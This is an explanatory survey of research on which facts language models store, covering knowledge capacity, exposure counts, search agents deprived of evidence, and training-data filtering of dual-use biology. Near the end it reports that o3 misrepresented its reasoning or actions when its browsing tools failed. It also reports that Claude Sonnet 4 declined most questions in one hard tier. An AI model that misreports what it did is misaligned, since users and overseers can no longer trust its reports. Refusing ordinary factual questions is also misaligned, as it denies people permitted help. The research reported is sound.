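One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct candidates and four incorrect ones form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer ordered three pairs correctly, asking the model to verify each answer ordered five correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

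Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Neither the 40% nor the 9% can be compared with WikiProfile's 25–33%, which is a share of facts, whereas the 40% is the difference between two ways of ranking answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models, so the 40% gap may not hold for GPT-5.

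Hidden knowledge of this kind is less useful than knowledge a model can state, because the right answer must first be on the list of candidates. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may be able to recall some hidden knowledge when given the right context. If so, a passage from the original article might help a model produce an answer that is missing from the list.

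### An encyclopedia written from the weights

In all these tests, someone has to choose the questions. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) let the models choose the subjects instead. GPT-5-mini started with an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, without search or documents, and marked the terms that deserved their own articles. It then wrote those articles and marked more terms, continuing until it had written about a million. Two open-weight models wrote roughly 120,000 articles each. Although all three models started with Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections when compared at that size.

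Their companion paper, *LLMpedia* (2026), reports a check of the results against Wikipedia. Of 1,000 random GPT-5-mini articles, 567 had a Wikipedia counterpart. A language model extracted up to ten claims from each of those 567 and compared them with the matching Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for 30.5%. Support fell from 94% in articles one link away from Bush to 56% in those six links away, while contradictions never exceeded 2%.

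Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the dominant failure is "silence, not error". Silence here means that Wikipedia had nothing on a claim, not that GPT-5-mini declined to answer. The model wrote the unsupported claims as fluently as the others. They could be obscure facts that it learned elsewhere or plausible inventions, and Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that the evidence can't separate the two. In their sample page, on the annual meeting of a computational linguistics society, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims, and other websites supported five of the remaining six. That result is encouraging but not typical, since the websites they trusted still left 41.8% of claims undecided for subjects that Wikipedia lacks.

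The low error rate therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-5-mini knows. The contents of the articles don't either, because a model writing an article in one pass leaves a lot out, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that an omission doesn't show ignorance. WikiProfile supports this warning, since GPT-5-mini encoded 82.8% of the facts in WikiProfile but directly recalled only 43.5%. More thinking is not a simple remedy. In a trial with 500 articles, it reduced precision, the share of supported claims among those that could be settled using Wikipedia, from 94.7% to 90.7%, because the model added speculative detail.

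### What a failed answer is worth as evidence

WikiProfile can be used to estimate how often a fact that a model failed to give was in its weights. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on 38.5% of the facts, but it had encoded about 88% of those. The share was 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63% for Gemma 3 27B and 14% for Gemma 3 1B. Failures therefore rarely meant that the strongest models lacked the fact, though they usually did for the smallest model.

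These percentages apply to facts that were almost certainly in the training data, and would be much lower for facts that a developer had successfully filtered out. But a plain question can't show whether the filtering succeeded. A more demanding test would give the model the text surrounding the missing fact, let it reason before answering, ask about the fact in both directions, and draw several answers. It would also include an unfiltered model of the same size, because the surrounding text helps both models guess. If only the unfiltered model completes the passages, that is much better evidence that the facts never got into the filtered model's weights.

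## How many facts fit in a model's weights

A model may also lack a fact because it has no capacity left to store it, or because the fact appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it. Knowledge capacity is the amount of factual information a model can store, usually given in bits per parameter. Research suggests that a small subject takes up a negligible part of this capacity, and that the number of times the training text states a fact matters far more. A developer who wants to keep an obscure technical subject out of a modest model therefore probably can't rely on the model's size, and may need to filter the subject out of the training data.

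### Counting facts in bits

Nobody can count the facts in a large web collection, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on text whose facts they could count. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program wrote the biographies from sentence templates, 50 for each attribute, and shuffled the sentences within each biography. The same biography therefore rarely appeared twice in training, even when its facts appeared a thousand times.

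A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so picking one of four takes two bits. The invented people have 263 possible employers, so specifying an employer takes about 8.0 bits. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, a field of study 6.6 and a pronoun 1. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it. Each person's details total about 47.6 bits.

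Allen-Zhu and Li work out how many of those bits a model has stored from the probabilities it gives to the correct details. A model that has stored nothing about Anya gives her true employer a probability of 1 in 263. If training raises that to one half, the model is one bit short of certainty, so it has stored about 7.0 of the 8.0 bits. This partial knowledge counts even though the model might name the wrong employer if asked. Words that carry no facts, such as "received mentorship and guidance", don't count.

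Over the whole dataset, the stored bits per parameter come to

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $P$ the number of parameters. $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. The terms $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a person's name and details, calculated like the training loss for Roosevelt's birth year but added up over only the tokens that state facts. With perfect knowledge of the details, $p_2$ is zero and the second term is the full 47.6 bits. With no knowledge, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the term is zero. The name term is smaller, because even a perfect model can't predict which person comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that a model with such low losses on randomly generated facts needs weights that hold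 at least about this many bits.

The experiments used versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Changing a model's depth or width made little difference. The names and details of 10 million people come to roughly 516 million bits, which would need about 258 million parameters at 2 bits each.

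The models could also use most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Accuracy was close to what the models achieved when completing the original biographies, and lower by a factor of about 1.2 in models filled to capacity. This ability depended on varied wording in the biographies. When each person had a single fixed biography, capacity fell only slightly, but the same researchers had earlier found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions. Similarly, BART could restore Wikipedia passages but couldn't answer questions about them.

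### Exposures, unrelated text and rounded weights

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in a model's training text. A single pass through a web collection might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States. The table gives the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under several conditions. For the rows with filler, they report the factor by which capacity fell, and the values shown are 1 bit divided by that factor.

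| Training text | Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Biographies only, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Biographies only, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 1,000 | about 0.7 |
| Biographies only | 100 | about 1 |
| Seven-eighths filler about 100 million other people | 100 | about 0.05 |
| Same filler | 300 | about 0.3 |
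| Same filler | 1,000 | about 0.8 |
| Same filler, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | about 0.5 |
| Seven-eighths filler about the same 1,000 people | 100 | about 1 |

At 100 exposures, the filler cut the capacity for useful facts to a twentieth, although the models learned almost nothing about the 100 million people in it, most of whom never came up. So the filler can't have used up the space. It slowed the learning of everything else, and more exposures recovered most of the loss. The low figures in the table therefore mostly measure how well the models learned, and the models still had space for more facts.

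This matters for specialist details that appear on only a few web pages among billions of unrelated ones. Real web text is less extreme than the filler because much of it is repetitive, and repetitive filler did no harm. Adding a marker to the start of each useful text also helped a great deal, and the models learned which marker went with useful text without being told. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose.

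People often round the weights of open-weight models so the models can run on cheaper hardware. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 removed almost none of the stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits removed more than half. These results come from one rounding program applied after training, and a program that accounted for rounding during training might preserve more.

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights take part in producing each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% of its weights at a time. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the model stored only 1.3 times less per weight than an ordinary model, counting all of its weights. Such a model can therefore use much less computation per token than an ordinary model of the same total size and still hold nearly as many facts.

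### Random strings and whole facts

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by measuring something different. Their training text was strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A random token is worth 11 bits, so a string is worth 704, and there are no rules of grammar or facts about the world that could help a model predict it. The researchers calculated how much shorter a description of each string became with the trained model available:

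$$\text{memorised bits} = H(x) - H(x \mid \hat\theta)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the information in the strings, and $H(x \mid \hat\theta)$ is the information still needed to specify them given the model. The researchers estimated the second quantity from the model's loss. They added strings until the total information memorized stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues subtract whatever a good general model of the same kind of text could already predict. They call the remainder unintended memorisation. If a model can calculate $2^{100}$, the answer doesn't count as memorised, even if the calculation was in its training data.

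The two estimates are closer than they look, because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn how English sentences about people work. The random strings used by Morris and colleagues contain nothing except the material being counted. Morris and colleagues also trained for a long time, and with a million strings their schedule would have shown each one about 2,000 times. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights doubled the space the weights occupy but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Both estimates come from models far smaller than those in use today, and most of the models Morris and colleagues used for this test had fewer than 10 million parameters.

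In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured capacity in whole facts instead of bits. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on facts from real records, such as a company's legal representative or founding date, and counted a fact as memorized only if the model produced exactly the right value. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95%. Capacity rose in proportion to model size when the number of passes through the data was fixed.

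Lu and colleagues then extended the line to Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. Storing all of it would take about 1,000 billion parameters (67 per fact) and 100 passes. They conclude that storing all public facts in a model's weights is almost implausible in ordinary pre-training. The figure of 67 is a rough guide at best, because the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a thousand. It is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures if a typical Wikidata fact contains several dozen bits.

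Lu and colleagues also found that their models stored related facts inefficiently. Learning to name a company's representative and to name the company from its representative used about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who explained their results with reversed questions by proposing that models routinely store a fact in both directions. Both findings could be right, because Lu and colleagues used tiny models and isolated records.

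### A specialist subject in a model with 7 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, although they estimated the size of those texts from word counts and didn't measure the facts in them.

Suppose that a specialist subject consists of 1,000 facts worth 50 bits each. The subject then contains

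$$1{,}000 \times 50 = 50{,}000 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{50{,}000}{2} = 25{,}000 \text{ parameters}$$

which is about 0.0004% of the model. Even a million such facts would take up only 0.36%.

This calculation assumes that each fact takes 50 bits. That is generous for a single fact, since all the details of an invented person together take less, but some technical facts need a paragraph to state. The calculation also assumes that the facts are independent, that the model already knows the subject's vocabulary, that training has presented each fact about 1,000 times in varied wording, and that the weights have not been rounded to 4 bits. The 2-bit figure must also hold for a model 14 times larger than the largest one tested. Finally, the calculation covers only facts that someone can write down, which leaves out the judgement and practical skill that many fields require.

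None of these assumptions affects the conclusion much. At 1,000 bits per fact, the subject needs 500,000 parameters, or 0.007% of the model. At 0.05 bits per parameter, the lowest figure in the table, the original 50,000 bits need a million parameters, or 0.014%. At the 67 parameters per fact reported by Lu and colleagues, the subject needs about 0.001% of the model. Even a model with 100 million parameters could hold the subject many times over.

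A model may not have room for everything in its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They also trained small models on increasing amounts of web text without duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until they were full, then began to rely on general patterns. Models trained on the largest collections completed passages from their training text no more often than passages that weren't in it.

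A specialist subject therefore competes with everything else on the web for space in the weights. It loses because it rarely appears in the training text, and the subject's size makes almost no difference. A developer can't rely on a small model being too full to learn a dangerous subject. Whether the model learns it depends on whether the facts are in the training text (coverage) and how often they appear there (exposure).

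### How many documents a fact needs

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of exposure to facts in real training text. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the documents in a model's training data that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

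BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Smaller models showed the same trend at lower levels. These scores are now dated, but the method remains useful because BLOOM's developers published its training data, which the companies behind today's leading models don't do.

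The document counts overstate the number of exposures. The researchers read 300 of the documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, about three out of ten documents would state the fact. If BLOOM could answer a quarter of the questions with ten documents, large models must learn at least some facts from far fewer than the 100 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, and a document can state the fact more than once, so three is not a reliable threshold.

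Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. When Kandpal and colleagues tested people who had the supporting documents in front of them, those people did best on the questions about rare facts. To test whether having more relevant training documents causes a model to answer better, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document they had matched to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. On questions that had few, both models did about equally poorly.

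This was in effect an early, blunt data-filtering experiment, since the deletions removed about 30% of the training text. It shows that filtering can prevent a model from learning facts it otherwise would. It also shows why a filter may appear to have no effect when tested on facts too rare for the unfiltered model to learn.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to score well on the rarest questions. That estimate is based on one family of models trained on one collection of text. The researchers also doubted that collecting more text would help much, because facts that were rare in one of the collections they compared were usually rare in the others.

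The timing of exposures may matter as well. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on who wrote various books, and it learned 76% of these facts. When they then trained it on the longitudes of companies, its score on the book facts fell to zero. Pre-training mixes subjects together, so real models don't forget this drastically. But a fact that appears only early in training has a good chance of being overwritten.

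### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Experiments have not yet settled whether current models store facts more efficiently than older ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026, later revised) tests this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. For some, the model must say when a university or a bridge opened. For others, it is given a computer scientist's name and must provide that person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. A model might narrow a founding date to the right century, but it has to have stored the year.

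The tiers come from six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. The seventh tier consists of questions that all six models missed. A later check removed 89 ambiguous questions, which left 1,311.

Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores:

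$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + \beta$$

where $A$ is the average share of correct answers over the seven tiers, $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $\beta$ is a constant. A model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at any moment, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found in their invented biographies.

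The method also works in reverse, estimating a model's size from its score, but the estimates are crude. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold either way, so for an estimate of 100 billion parameters it runs from 31 to 320 billion. Some of the close fit also comes from how the test was built, because Li sorted the questions by which sizes of model could answer them and discarded those that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

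Li found no clear evidence that newer models knew more than older models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over a similar period, fixed-size scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently learned to make small models reason much better without making them store many more facts.

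There was no statistically significant gain, but the confidence interval includes improvements of up to 4 points a year, roughly what a model gains from being 80% larger. The result does rule out the much faster improvement seen in reasoning.

### How much weight the probes can bear

Li is the paper's only author and the chief scientist of Pine AI, a company that sells AI assistants. According to the revised paper, a coding agent, Claude Code, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing under his direction. This makes an independent check more valuable than usual, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Two users of the LessWrong forum did such a check.

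Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis from Li's published code. The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, but according to the paper, the code rounded a tier's negative score up to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers or two places shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the strongest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion.

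In reply, Li said he had produced the work in about four days without review, and agreed that it couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges. Its range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, includes both earlier estimates.

The more relevant finding here, that the gain over time at fixed size is close to zero, held up in every version of the time trend that Sturb and LawrenceC refitted: with controls for vendor and model family, with and without the rounding, and without the reference models. This finding rests on open-weight models of known size, so the problems with the closed models don't affect it.

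The scores of individual models call for more caution, because a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15%. The newer model scored 21.5 points lower overall, though it may have known just as much.

### Why rare facts are missing when Wikipedia facts are not

The best models answered only 22–28% of the questions in Li's seventh tier, and the typical model answered about 8%, although the strongest models in WikiProfile had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Three differences between the tests explain at least part of this gap.

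WikiProfile's facts come from Wikipedia, which many other websites copy, while Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was familiar to more than 15% of the models. Li suggests that whether a model knows a fact depends on how often training text states that particular fact, and that fame is only a loose guide to this. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

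The tests also give the models different amounts of help. WikiProfile's encoding test supplies the article up to the missing words, whereas Li asks a plain question. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when the prompt contains more of the preceding text. The amount also grew with model size and with the number of copies of the text in the training data. Some of Li's missing facts might therefore reappear if the prompt included the text that leads up to them on a page that states them.

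The seventh tier includes only questions that six models have already failed, so this selection partly guarantees low scores there. Calderon and colleagues chose facts without requiring any model to miss them.

It is unclear how many of the seventh-tier facts are in the weights but can't be recalled. In WikiProfile, thinking before answering recovered many of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't give directly. In Li's test, thinking helped most in the third and fourth tiers and made no difference in the seventh. If many of the seventh-tier facts were stored but hard to recall, thinking should have recovered some of them, so most were probably never stored. An encoding test would check this directly, but Li didn't run one on his questions.

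A model of a given size is less likely to learn facts that appear rarely in its training text, which gives some help to a developer who wants to withhold a subject. This effect weakens as models grow. A model with 700 billion parameters may easily learn facts that one with 7 billion misses when trained on the same text, so experiments on filtering need to cover more than one size of model.

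## Search agents whose evidence was removed

A search tool can supply rare facts that a model never stored. Many current systems are search agents, which are language models that run a query, reason about the results and search again until they settle on an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested several agents without a search tool, and also with a search tool but without the documents that supported the answers. The agents did worse when they could search but couldn't find the evidence than when they couldn't search at all.

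### Three versions of the same test

The questions came from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions meant to require long and inventive web searches. They have short answers and concern old facts. In a typical one, the model must name a school from clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

With full search, an agent could search the web, open pages and run code for up to 250 steps. In the closed-book version, it had no tools.

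For the third version, the LiveBrowseComp team needed a search engine whose contents they controlled, so they used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents built around the BrowseComp questions. Its builders had OpenAI's o3 find documents supporting the clues in each question, and people checked and corrected the results. They also added hard negatives, which are pages that look relevant but don't lead to the answer. The LiveBrowseComp team deleted the supporting documents and kept the rest, so an agent could search as usual but got back only irrelevant or misleading pages.

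According to *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), the builders dropped questions when o3 found no valid documents or people couldn't repair its mistakes, leaving 830 questions. Dropping the others could favour well-documented facts, which models are more likely to have learned. The effect seems small, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% closed-book on the full set and 22.5% in the comparison below, which appears to use the reduced set.

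The table shows the percentage of questions that six open-weight models answered correctly. The first column uses a stricter score than the other two.

| Model | Full search (average of four attempts) | Closed-book (any of four attempts) | Supporting documents removed (any of four attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
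| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 62.0 | 26.1 | 6.2 |

MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score and the largest fall, but the other five models' average also fell, from 22.5% to 5.8%.

### What four attempts add

The last two columns use a measure called pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of solving the question is

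$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

so a model with a 10% chance on each attempt solves the question 34% of the time.

MiniMax's 44.5% could therefore mean that it answered 44.5% of the questions correctly on all four attempts, or that it answered each of those questions correctly only once in four. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be 44.5% in the first case and about 11% in the second, and the actual figure is somewhere between them. With full search, MiniMax scored 73.0% on pass@4 and 60.4% on average.

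A right answer might also be an educated guess. The closed-book instructions told models to commit to a candidate that fit most of the clues, and to guess when uncertain. BrowseComp questions contain many clues, which makes such guesses easier.

Other models do far worse on these questions without search. *DeepStress* (2026) gives GPT-5-mini a closed-book score of 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, although it answered 61–69% of the questions in HotpotQA, an older multi-step set. The 44.5% is the best result from one group of models under generous scoring, so it doesn't show how much a typical model knows about BrowseComp.

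### Why the scores fell below closed-book

On average, a model answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly at least once closed-book but never when it searched after the researchers had removed the evidence. The weights were the same in both settings, so the model still had whatever knowledge it had used to answer closed-book, but something about the search suppressed those answers.

Misleading documents probably explain much of the fall. An agent whose first guess is the right school may read several pages about a similar one and switch. The instructions also differed. The default search instructions told the agent to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation, while the closed-book instructions encouraged guessing. An agent that follows the search instructions may abandon a correct guess that it cannot confirm.

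The researchers argue that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. One possible objection is that a true answer usually leaves some trace on the web, so finding none is a reason to doubt the answer.

That argument is weaker here because the researchers had deleted the traces, though the agent had no way of knowing that. Giving the models the misleading pages together with the closed-book instructions would separate the two causes, but the study doesn't include that test.

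Other experiments show that unhelpful text alone can suppress correct answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting text to existing tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.4% with nothing added, 72.0% with random documents in its context, and 69.8% with misleading ones, so random documents did nearly as much harm as misleading ones. On BBEH-Mini, a set of reasoning problems, random documents lowered its score by only four points, but misleading ones lowered it from 70.2% to 35.2%.

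Misleading documents reduce accuracy even when the correct document is also present. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents that always included the correct evidence. With only that evidence, it answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, and mixing in pages that answered a slightly different question reduced it to 55.6%. When the researchers also added pages with false claims or false dates, and hid the web addresses, the score fell to 34.0%.

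Filtering the documents first can help. When a reasoning model discarded pages that seemed irrelevant or unreliable, GPT-5.4-mini's score in the hardest condition rose from 34.0% to 43.1%. But the same method lowered the score of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 28.6% to 18.9%, perhaps because it also discarded good evidence.

### Where the queries came from

LiveBrowseComp also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries drew this information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document. The share exceeded 60% in later rounds. Some of these queries may not be guesses, because an agent can also work out a new name from documents it has already read.

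Agents also often ignored good evidence. The four models with reported figures used a supporting document within three rounds of a search returning it only 25–32% of the time. This fits the researchers' explanation that agents often think of an answer first and then search to check it. If the supporting documents have been removed, the check fails even when the answer is right.

The 6.2% is therefore misleadingly low for a developer who wants to withhold a fact. A user who switches search off, or asks for a best guess, may recover some of the missing answers. The researchers also had a checked list of supporting documents for each question, so they could remove evidence more thoroughly than a filter on the open web could.

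OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, then checked whether the model's response misrepresented its reasoning or actions. This happened in 61% of o3's responses and 11% of those from gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it couldn't complete a task. So a user may not be able to tell from the response that the search failed.

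### Questions about the previous 90 days

The LiveBrowseComp team wrote 335 questions to test search with less help from stored knowledge. The team filtered famous events out of recent records of news, films, games, software flaws, sport and earthquakes, and annotators started from what remained. Every question needed at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. Checkers searched for older pages and discarded a question if these could replace all the recent ones.

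One question asks for the title of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026, given its theme and its two production companies. No model trained before then could have learned the title.

Every model scored below 2% closed-book, with the same closed-book instructions as before. If four blind guesses were enough to solve many questions of this kind, the scores would have been higher. Most of the closed-book success on BrowseComp therefore probably came from stored knowledge or inferences based on it, although the two sets don't have exactly the same kinds of answers.

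With search on, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but its results table shows drops of 14 to 36 points. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. This supports the view that stored knowledge helped the agents on BrowseComp.

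A model can get a low closed-book score even when its weights contain the answer. One of the new questions asks in which year a flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, which a model could easily have learned, but without search it can't tell which tool the question is about, because identifying the tool requires looking up a different flaw, disclosed in 2026.

The new facts were obscure as well as recent, so the result can't show how much recency alone matters. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote questions about major news events from November and December 2025. Without search, nine model configurations scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. Prominent events are easier to guess even when they happen after training, and some correct answers came from reasoning. GPT-5.2 and other leading models answered that the CIA was the US agency that had struck a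 dock in Venezuela, which they could infer from its history of covert operations abroad.

Benchmark designers can also screen out such questions. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tested candidate questions on models without internet access and removed the easier ones, leaving 423 questions in 13 languages.

### The same models with search on and off

The next table compares models with and without search. The figures for o3 on SimpleQA come from the GPT-5 system card and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Hu and colleagues' 144 questions are mostly about facts that change over days or weeks. Zhang and colleagues also report GPT-5's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

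| Model | Questions | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | SimpleQA | 54% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | News from late 2025 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | News from late 2025 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Changing facts | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changing facts | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24.8% | 30.7% |

The gains depend partly on how well a model searches. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a search tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on a set of French trivia questions from 47% to 79%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 51% to 63%. Search can also inflate scores, because an agent may find a web page that reveals the test's answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this problem. The two scores for o3 come from system cards published three weeks apart, possibly for slightly different versions of the model.

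### Which facts depend on search

The need for search is clearest for recent facts, because a model can't learn about an event from text written before it happened. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% of the news questions without search, 62.5% when allowed one query and 74.0% when allowed five. Limiting the number of searches therefore withholds much less than blocking search altogether.

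Models, especially smaller ones, may need search for rare facts even when those facts are years old. A model is much more likely to need a document for the details of one person's life than to explain a well-known idea. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of factual claims in longer answers that were wrong. In biographies, o3's error rate was 24.2% without browsing and 5.7% with it. In answers about broad concepts, the rates were 5.9% and 4.5%.

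Facts that change are harder to classify. A model can answer correctly from its weights as long as the fact hasn't changed since training. Without search, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 72.2% of the questions in FreshQA, an older set whose answers change over time, and 47.4% of its questions about fast-changing facts. Once a fact changes, the model needs search to find the new value, but old pages stay online and can turn up alongside new ones. Hu and colleagues found that the two best models in their test failed mainly by mishandling evidence they had already retrieved, often because other pages conflicted with it.

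Models depend much less on search for stable facts that many pages repeat, such as Claude Shannon's birth date. GPT-5 gained only six points from search on Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that search also adds little when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Blocking search or filtering its results would therefore make very little difference in these cases.

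## A model trained without dual-use biology

Switching off search doesn't change a model's weights, so it does little to remove facts the model has already learned. To find out what a model lacks when facts are left out of its training, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their training text, which is expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for dual-use biology, knowledge that serves medicine and research but could also help someone do harm. The researchers worked at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open-weight models, and had a $476,000 computing contract for the training runs. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

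The filtered models knew much less about dual-use biology than an unfiltered model did and were about as capable at everything else. But given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it almost as well as the unfiltered one.

### Two stages of filtering

The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had already labelled as containing proxy knowledge, harmless expert knowledge that tends to go together with hazardous knowledge. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out scientific terms from these papers and kept the 6,178 that were fairly specific to the subject. A program then searched about 410 million web documents for the terms on this blocklist and let through the 91.6% that contained fewer than two of them.

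The blocklist is broad. It includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so plenty of ordinary medical writing contains two of its terms. In a trial on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those it was meant to catch, but they made up only 44–58% of all the documents it flagged.

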